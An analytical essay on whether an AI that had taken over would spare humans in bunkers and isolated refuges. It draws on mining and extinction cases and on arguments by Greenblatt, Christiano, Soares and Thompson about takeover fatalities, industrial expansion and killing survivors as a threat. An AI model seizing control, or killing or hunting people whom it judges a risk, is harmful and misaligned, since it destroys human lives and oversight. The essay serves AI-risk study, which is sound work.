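Malaysia's limestone hills are isolated from one another, and many small animals live on only one of them. The tiny snail *Plectostoma sciaphilum*, discovered in 1952, lived only on Bukit Panching, a hill in the state of Pahang. *A cybertaxonomic revision of the micro-landsnail genus Plectostoma Adam* (Liew, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2014) lists it as extinct because quarrying has removed the entire hill. Water now covers the site. Scientific American's *Microjewels* dates the loss to 2003. An earlier assessment for the Red List, the world's main catalogue of threatened species, had rated the snail critically endangered.

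Bukit Panching was one of four isolated hills within 15 kilometres. Quarries had also removed more than half of Bukit Sagu and were about to remove the rest of Bukit Tenggek. *Going, going....narrowly endemic snails in Malaysia at imminent risk of extinction* (Whitten, 2015) reported that the only natural habitat left on Tenggek for three rare snails was two tufts of forest at the top.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which compiles the Red List, wrote to the cement company YTL in January 2015 to warn it of the coming extinctions. Mongabay's *Cement company may have caused global extinction of 3 snail species* (2016) reports that YTL had not replied a year and a half later. YTL told Mongabay that it quarried only Sagu and was investigating the other claims. By then Whitten was fairly confident that all three snails were extinct.

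Saving them might have cost very little. Jaap Vermeulen, an expert on these hills, told Mongabay that a survey is cheap compared with opening a quarry. He recommends leaving small, isolated hills alone and quarrying large or clustered ones. Species confined to one hill can often survive on half of it if the quarried part is allowed to recover, according to a researcher in Mongabay's *Newly discovered snails at risk of extinction* (2014). Yet Whitten found that the larger cement companies wrote on their websites almost entirely about restoring land after quarrying, typically by turning pits into wetlands.

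Publicity may have worked better at Gunung Kanthan, another Malaysian hill. Mongabay's *Scientists name new endangered species after the company* (2014) describes a snail there that zoologists named *Charopa lafargei* after Lafarge, the cement company quarrying the hill. By 2016 Lafarge was surveying nearby hills for the snail.

A hill can also lose its snails while still standing. On Bukit Chintamanis, which an old quarry had partly removed, a biologist once counted several thousand *Plectostoma retrovertens* on a single rock face. Liew and colleagues found three there in August 2010, although the face and its plants seemed unchanged. They do not establish the cause, but the owners of the surrounding plantations periodically clear and replant the land.

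### The rock shelters at Juukan Gorge

On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron mine. People had used one of them for about 46,000 years. The shelters were on the land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, who regard the gorge as sacred.

Rio Tinto knew this from surveys it had commissioned. The state government approved the destruction in December 2013. The following year, archaeologists excavated the site to save what they could and recovered about 7,000 objects, including 4,000-year-old plaited human hair whose DNA linked it to the people who own the land today. The approval stood because state law provided no way to reopen it when new evidence appeared.

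An Australian parliamentary inquiry reported in *Never Again* (2020) that Rio Tinto had considered four designs for the pit, three of which would have spared the shelters. The company chose the fourth to reach another eight million tonnes of high-grade ore, worth about 135 million Australian dollars and equal to roughly nine days of its iron ore shipments from the region at the time. It did not tell the landowners about the alternatives.

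The landowners learned of the blast about a week beforehand, when they asked to visit the site. Rio Tinto told them it could not safely remove the explosives. It did remove the charges from seven holes, because those charges threatened other heritage sites it had no permission to destroy.

After a public outcry, Rio Tinto's chief executive and two other senior managers lost their jobs. Its competitor BHP, which had just received permission to destroy about 40 Aboriginal sites, promised not to disturb them without further consultation. Western Australia brought in a stricter heritage law in July 2023 but repealed it that November after protests from farmers and other landowners.

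### The oil drill at Lake Peigneur

The accident that drained Lake Peigneur began on 20 November 1980, when a crew working for Texaco was drilling for oil from a platform on the lake. A salt mine extended beneath the lake, and about 50 people were in it. The mine was decades old, and Texaco knew it was there.

The drill jammed about 370 metres down, and the crew abandoned the platform when it began to tilt. The hole was only about 36 centimetres wide, but the lake's fresh water quickly widened it by dissolving the surrounding salt. Within hours, the lake had drained into the mine, taking the platform, 11 barges and about 25 hectares of land with it. An electrician in the mine saw the water and raised the alarm. All the miners escaped, the last of them in a lift that carried eight people at a time.

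Federal investigators could not establish the cause because the flood had destroyed most of the evidence. The usual explanation is that someone misread the coordinates and placed the platform over the mine. If so, knowing that the mine existed was not enough to avoid it without also knowing exactly where it was. The miners could escape to a safe surface, but people in a refuge might not have one.

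### Extinction without a hunter

In 1992 the World Conservation Monitoring Centre compiled the causes of animal extinctions since 1600. Where it could identify a cause, introduced species accounted for 39 per cent, habitat destruction for 36 per cent and hunting for 23 per cent. About three-quarters of these extinctions happened without people hunting the animals. Many of the introduced species, such as rats and cats, did hunt the animals that died out, but people had seldom brought them for that purpose. The true share of habitat destruction is probably higher, because it often kills small animals that nobody has described.

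The threats to surviving species look similar. In a 2016 review in *Nature*, Sean Maxwell and colleagues examined the threats to 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species. Farming affected 62 per cent of them, logging about 47 per cent and hunting about 19 per cent, with many species facing more than one threat. The researchers grouped logging with hunting and fishing as overexploitation, the largest category at 72 per cent. That grouping is misleading here because loggers want the trees and harm the birds that nest in them only as a side effect.

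### Work that stopped or moved

Discovering people or species at an extraction site has sometimes led to their protection. In August 2023, 59 per cent of Ecuador's voters chose to end oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, where the Tagaeri and Taromenane live in isolation. The state oil company had warned that ending drilling there would cost nearly $14 billion over two decades. The company closed the first well a year after the vote, and the government said that closing the rest would take at least five years.

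At Niyamgiri in eastern India, the mining company Vedanta wanted to mine bauxite from a hill that the Dongria Kondh people hold sacred. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that village councils should decide whether the mine would violate the Dongria Kondh's religious rights. All 12 councils that voted opposed it, and the government refused permission in January 2014.

The large land snail *Powelliphanta augusta* lived only on a ridge above a coal seam at Mount Augustus, New Zealand. Before the state-owned company Solid Energy dug up the ridge, workers collected some 6,000 snails. They released many on new ground and kept the rest in refrigerated containers. In 2011 a faulty thermostat froze 800 of the snails to death. The species survived only because people were willing to look after it for years.

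Cost alone does not explain these outcomes. Sparing the shelters at Juukan Gorge would have cost Rio Tinto little, while Ecuador's voters gave up billions. What mattered more was whether anyone who cared also had the legal power to stop the work. The landowners at Juukan Gorge cared but had no veto, whereas the villagers at Niyamgiri effectively had one. (These cases can't show how often mining spares what it finds, because a mine that quietly avoids a rare snail seldom makes the news, and neither does one that destroys a snail nobody has described.)

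A precise map made to protect isolated peoples can also help outsiders reach them. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* reports advice that governments should map these peoples' land from a distance so that they can keep miners and loggers out. Survival International publishes only a deliberately rough map of the Hongana Manyawa's territory, to avoid helping people who want to reach them.

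### Where an AI industry would differ

An AI industry could be far more dangerous than the companies in these cases. Most of those companies faced pressure from courts, voters, investors or customers, and the shelters and the snail's hill were still lost. An AI that had taken control would face no such pressure. Human companies can also spare sites more easily, because surface mines occupy only about 0.1 per cent of the land and there is usually ore elsewhere. An industry that needed most of the land could not simply go around every refuge.

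In other ways an AI industry might do less harm. Much of the danger on Halmahera comes from human workers and settlers, who carry diseases and compete for land. Robots do not catch diseases such as measles, and they have no reason to hunt the forest's deer or persuade its inhabitants to settle in villages. An AI with no investors to reassure would also have less reason than a mining company to deny that people lived there, although admitting it would help those people only if the AI cared about them.

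Unlike snails, people can also choose a site far from useful ore, and nomads can move when miners arrive. Some of the Hongana Manyawa have already fled deeper into the forest, but each concession leaves them less forest to flee into. Their territory averages more than six square kilometres per person, so they can run short of food while most of the forest is still standing.

A bunker needs far less land, and rock protects it from much of what harms people outside. But like a snail confined to one hill, it cannot move away from extraction. A submarine can move away as long as some of the sea remains untouched by industry.

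## What an AI might do with a refuge it had found

A survey that reveals a refuge does not destroy it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break extinction scenarios into steps and point out that evidence for one step does not support the whole chain. An AI that found a refuge, or had data that could reveal one, might do any of five things.

| What the AI does | What it has to know | What it has to want |
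|---|---|---|
| Digs on without noticing | Nothing | The rock |
| Digs on knowingly | That people are there | The rock, more than it wants the people alive |
| Leaves an exclusion zone | Where they are and what keeps them alive | The people alive, at least slightly |
| Moves the people | How to keep them alive elsewhere | Both the people and the rock |
| Kills them as a threat | That people are there | Safety from anything they might build |

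An AI might also leave the ground alone because it has no use for it. It could do this without knowing about the refuge or caring about the people inside. Moving the people would be the most demanding option, because the AI would have to look after them permanently, and even well-meant care can fail, as it did for the snails that New Zealand kept in refrigerators.

### The price of going round

A cylinder of ground around a refuge, 1 kilometre in radius and 4 kilometres deep, covers about 3.1 of the world's 149 million square kilometres of land. It therefore holds about one part in 50 million of the top four kilometres of all land. A thousand such cylinders hold about one part in 50,000.

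A pillar of rock four kilometres high might not stand once the machines had removed everything around it. If the sides sloped at 45 degrees, the zone would be 5 kilometres in radius at the bottom and contain ten times as much rock as the pillar. A thousand such zones would still contain only one part in 5,000 of the rock.

The cylinder weighs 34 billion tonnes, a third of what humanity now extracts in a year. An industry near the end of the 23-year excavation would dig that much in one second.

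An AI would give up much more by sparing the refuge if it sits on good ore and the industry is still small. Today's mines average 3.8 square kilometres, so a zone of this size could take up most of one. Rio Tinto was unwilling to give up nine days' worth of ore shipments to save the rock shelters at Juukan Gorge.

The people also need food, air, water and cooling. For 150 people in a sealed shelter under a surface at 100 °C, the power needed is roughly as follows.

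| Need | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|
| Lamps for growing food | 750 |
| Oxygen, made by splitting water | 33 |
| Fresh water from the sea, 100 litres each a day | 2 |
| Pumping the heat out, at half the ideal efficiency | 400 |

The total is about 1.2 megawatts, or 8 kilowatts a person. This is slightly high, because the crops would give back most of the oxygen. Jebari's reactor could supply eight times that. If the AI had to supply it, the shelter would use one part in 5 billion of the 6 petawatts from Binder's land-covering solar panels. Keeping all eight billion people this way would take 64 terawatts, which is about 1 per cent of the same supply and more than three times what humanity uses now. An industry that stayed on Earth would therefore give up a noticeable share of its power to save everybody, but almost none to save only the people in refuges.

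An AI would have to give up more to protect people who live outdoors than to protect people in bunkers. The territory of the isolated Hongana Manyawa alone is slightly larger than the area of a thousand of the cylinders, and a boundary around their forest would not keep out heat. To hold the warming to 0.7 °C, the AI would have to limit its waste heat to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, which is 67 times humanity's present energy use. An industry that started at today's size would reach that limit after six doublings, and would then have to grow in space or wait.

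### What a delay costs

Greenblatt argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that this waiting is the main drawback for the AIs of keeping people alive. He thinks it would probably delay the industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach.

He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Nearly all the resources an AI could ever use lie in other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe is carrying those out of reach. A probe that left now at almost the speed of light could eventually get to galaxies that are today up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance R by one light year. The volume within reach is proportional to R³, so the share lost in a year is

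3/R = 3/(16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^−10.

A month's delay means a loss of one part in 66 billion, so a loss of one billionth corresponds to a delay of about five and a half years. Greenblatt's figure therefore leaves a margin. He thinks preserving the Earth's environment would mean a larger loss than keeping people in a shelter, but probably still less than a billionth. That holds if preserving the environment delays the industry by less than about five years.

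A comment on *On Eating the Sun* also puts the cost in the early years. Taking the Sun apart a few centuries late would hardly matter, the commenter argues, whereas it would cost something not to bulldoze the Earth for industry straight away. (The sunlight that Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to refuse us, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), is a later bill, due only when they enclose the Sun.)

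Christiano had made much the same estimate in 2023, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people, and that sparing them would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He observed that most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He concluded that even a weak preference about people, for or against, would outweigh so small a gain in resources.

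### Greenblatt's estimates

If sparing people takes that few resources, their survival depends mostly on whether the AI is willing to give up any at all. Greenblatt tries to quantify this in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes". He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and he defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

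He thinks the industrial expansion of an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone. He puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep them alive at 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive fails to save them at 20 per cent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 per cent that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises this a little because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people, and because some AIs might not want a fast expansion. That leaves roughly a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

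| Cause | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt combines the three and estimates about a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction given an AI takeover, and expects about half of the people now alive to die.

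An AI with only a small motive to save people might save little else. It might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, he writes, yet keep humans alive in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run the copies as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He counts the scanning as death unless the people would accept it on reflection. Anyone already living in a working bunker would be among the easiest people to save, since the AI would not have to build a shelter or round anyone up.

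The 85 per cent chance that an AI has a small motive to spare people matters more than any other number here, and it has the least support. Greenblatt mentions two sources for the motive. An AI might care slightly about people because of the preferences it ended up with, or someone else might offer it something in return for sparing them. The offer could come from aliens it expects to meet, or, in what is known as acausal trade, from distant parties it can never contact but whose choices it can predict and take into account. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using the midpoint, 12.5 per cent, in place of 85 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70 per cent to 10. The chance of mass death from industrial expansion would then be nearer 90 per cent than 25.

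Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it. He thinks an AI might moderately often care about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them and discard the originals. Christiano answers that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many routes by which an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. Neither has a superintelligence to observe, so they disagree about how much to infer from humans, who do spare weaker creatures when they give up little by doing so.

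Greenblatt starts from the claim that an AI without any such motive would kill everyone, which is also too strong. The claim holds if the AI's industry covers or overheats the planet. But an indifferent AI that covered only a tenth of the ground and limited its heat would leave most bunkers intact.

### Why a small price might go unpaid

Soares's basic point, which nobody in the exchange disputes, is that an AI that places no value on people will not give up even a trillionth of its resources to keep them. Let v be the most the AI would give up for a refuge to survive, and c what it loses by going round the refuge. It spares the refuge if v is greater than c, so when v is zero, it digs whenever c is positive. But c is negative where the rock is worth less to the AI than the energy needed to dig it. The AI then gains by going round, even if v is zero. This is true of the bunker in barren granite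 for as long as the industry has better rock elsewhere.

A tiny share can be a large amount. By common estimates there are some 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a month's delay would put about a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars, out of reach. An AI that compared a few thousand people with that many stars might let the people die, even if it mildly preferred them alive. Greenblatt's argument works for an AI that sets aside a share of what it has for minor causes, but not for one that adds everything up on a single scale. People do some of each, and many who care about totals would still refuse to kill a village to gain a distant galaxy.

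An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting. Greenblatt accepts that small motives may fail if a month's delay reduces the prize's value to the AI by much more than one part in a million. An AI that valued next year's results just 1 per cent less than this year's would lose one part in 1,200 from a month's wait, which is over 50 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, because the prize would lose much of its value before they won it, and more likely to accept a deal with humans. This is convincing for a very impatient AI, but at 1 per cent a year, a three-year takeover would reduce the prize's value by only 3 per cent, which would hardly deter the AI.

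Sparing a single bunker causes a much shorter delay, because nobody has to round up the occupants and digging around them delays the late-stage industry by a second rather than a month. An impatient AI is therefore a greater danger to forests, islands and the climate than to a self-sufficient shelter.

When AIs compete, the importance of a pause also depends on how fast they grow. Suppose two equally large AIs both double every year and one of them pauses for a month. Its rival ends up 6 per cent larger. If they double every month, the rival ends up twice as large, which could decide a war. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than an AI simply not caring about humans. Soares doubts that there would be long fights over resources, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. The AIs could also all agree to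 wait, but only if they wanted to. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, the American and Chinese AIs avoid a war by building a common successor, which then wipes out humanity.

An AI that spared a refuge would also have to keep giving up the resources there. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes several hopeful assumptions, including fairly kind AIs, good defences and an Earth with protected status from the outset, but still guesses, without great confidence, that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later. AIs copy and modify themselves, and those that take more resources leave more descendants. A single such lineage is enough to start the process. Once the AIs have used up the rest of the solar system, only the protected zone remains untouched.

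The author illustrates this with a session of Factorio, a computer game about building an automated industry on an inhabited planet. He had decided to spare the native creatures, and took the trouble to find an oil field that wasn't in the middle of a colony. But one of his iron mines was near a small encampment that kept attacking it. As his factory grew, wiping out the encampment became easier and more tempting. He never did it, because he got distracted and his character died. A game is weak evidence about superintelligence, but even a small yearly risk adds up. If the AIs have a 1 per cent chance of abolishing an exclusion zone each year, it has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent, that chance falls to 8 per cent.

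Finally, an AI may mean to spare people and never get round to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small aims that take few resources but are unrelated to their main business. The Malaysian quarry companies, for example, could have surveyed a hill for snails for very little money. He thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better at such things, and thinks it unlikely that an AI would slightly want people alive, know it, and still do nothing. An AI could assign the job to a copy of itself.

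That copy would still have to find the refuges before the excavators did. If it checked only the places where it already knew people lived, it would miss the sealed, silent shelters that are hardest to detect, so a kind AI can do less for refuges that are better hidden.

### Survivors as a threat

Soares's second argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* does not depend on resources. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to destroy humanity than to secure every machine against a future rival, or to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building one.

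An AI that came across a bunker in worthless rock would otherwise have no reason to touch it, but this argument would give it a reason to open the bunker, deliberately kill the people inside, and look for other bunkers.

How much of a threat a small group could pose depends on what is in the refuge. The reactor Jebari has in mind could run about 7,000 H100s, the AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At 40 per cent of their nominal speed, they could do the computing used to train GPT-4 (by common estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations) in around three months. So a refuge with a stock of chips and the right people could train a capable model, though it would be easier for the occupants to bring in a finished one on a hard drive. The bunker that Sutskever reportedly promised his colleagues at OpenAI would therefore pose a greater threat to a ruling AI than any other refuge on Earth.

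Even that bunker would start far behind, since its 10 megawatts would have to double about 29 times to match the AI's 6 petawatts. A rival there would never catch up unless it grew faster than the AI's industry, and it could hardly grow at all without coming out to mine and build. The more serious danger to the AI is that software could escape through a cable and take over machines the AI already had.

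Most refuges have no computer chips and no means of making them. The Hongana Manyawa have neither chips nor electricity. If 150 survivors came out of a shelter with only hand tools and their numbers grew by 2 per cent a year, they would need nearly 450 years to reach a million, and a country of a million farmers would still have no chip factories. An AI could leave such groups alone for centuries and check on them occasionally.

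Weakness alone would not save them from an AI that was wholly indifferent, however. Such an AI would kill them whenever

pL > k,

where p is the chance that they ever cause serious trouble, L is what the AI would lose if they did, and k is what it costs to kill them. For a known bunker k may be a day's work for one drilling rig, while L could be the AI's entire future. A very small p is then enough.

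An AI that cared slightly about humans could also deal with the risk by confiscating the chips, cutting the cables and posting a guard. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Shulman adds, in the same discussion, that several superintelligent guards for every human would need few resources compared with feeding the humans. Soares is right that killing eight billion people is simpler than watching them, but the difference is small for one shelter with a single door. An AI that cared enough to set up an exclusion zone would probably care enough to post the guard as well.

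The two motives are hard to separate in *AI 2027*. Its AI spends about three months building around humans, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, until it finds them "too much of an impediment". It kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. People in cities may well be in the way of a solar farm, but submarine crews are not, and the story gives no separate reason for hunting them down. The obvious candidate is fear of a rival AI. A note to the story does describe a means of hunting them, a fleet of a few thousand undersea drones, built for an earlier arms race, that can find and follow nuclear submarines. Another note says the AI could preserve the Earth if the planet were special to it, and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead.

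### What a hidden group could offer

People who cannot rely on an AI's kindness might still give it a reason to leave them alone. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson, of the University of Mississippi, works out when that could succeed. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for humans and wants zinc, which they own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

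If a government can punish theft at a cost it is willing to bear, the AI trades. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can flee to a rival that steals less, so the AI takes only part of their zinc. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still does not take everything, because people who lose everything stop producing. Let S be what it gains by taking all the zinc at once, s what it can take in each later period from people who have given up, and T what it can collect every period as a tax. It prefers the tax if

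δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is the value it puts on a gain one period later, as a share of the same gain now. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 1, for instance, it taxes if δ is at least 4/9.

In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more unless the AI pays in advance, since it cannot steal zinc that nobody has made. The AI pays if trade, discounted for the wait, is worth more to it than ignoring them. Otherwise it ignores them, because they have too little to be worth robbing. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

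The occupants of a hidden refuge cannot fine a superintelligence or cut off its power. They also cannot move a bunker to another AI's territory, though they might move a submarine. The AI's patience would not protect them much either, because patience only restrains an AI that wants what people will produce later. A person can do about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of physical work in a day, while the lamps that grow that person's food use 120 kilowatt-hours. The work is therefore worth less than the food, as in Yudkowsky's example of horses whose labour is worth less than their hay.

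An AI that ignores the people in a refuge may still dig through the ground they live in. In Thompson's model, being ignored leaves people worse off than trade would but better off than theft would, because they keep what little they have. But the AI in his model seeks their output, whereas a mining AI seeks the ground itself, which they cannot withhold because it already exists.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them as a side effect. People might bribe it to do less damage, provided both sides could easily define and enforce the deal, and the worse the damage, the more they would be willing to pay. The 150 people in a bunker would give everything they had, but that might be worth less to the AI than the ore beneath them. A bribe would be most likely to work in poor rock, where the AI had little reason to dig anyway.

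People in a refuge might have something rarer than labour to offer. An AI curious about its origins could value living people, their languages or their memories. In *AI 2027*, humans can still earn a little by finding old equipment and selling it for scrap, and the AI keeps scans of their brains for study. It takes those scans by force, however, and an AI could likewise steal anything else people offered, except what they had yet to say or make.

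Threatening the AI would probably do the occupants more harm than good. They could sabotage a nearby mine, but an industry that doubles every year would replace the machinery almost at once. Their only serious threat would be to release a rival AI, and that would give the ruling AI a reason to kill them that it had previously lacked.

People in a refuge would have to reveal themselves to bargain with the AI. Suppose the AI digs wherever it likes without looking for people, and will eventually dig up a share C of the ground at their depth. If they stay hidden, they survive with probability 1 − C. If they come forward, they survive with probability q, the chance that the AI spares people it knows about. Coming forward gives them the better chance when q is greater than 1 − C. If q is 70 per cent, Greenblatt's rough figure, this is true when the AI will eventually dig up more than 30 per cent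 of the ground. If q is 10 per cent, the sceptical reader's figure, the AI would have to dig up more than 90 per cent. They could not know C in advance, and waiting to see would be risky, because an industry that doubles every year goes from digging up 30 per cent of the ground to all of it in about 21 months.
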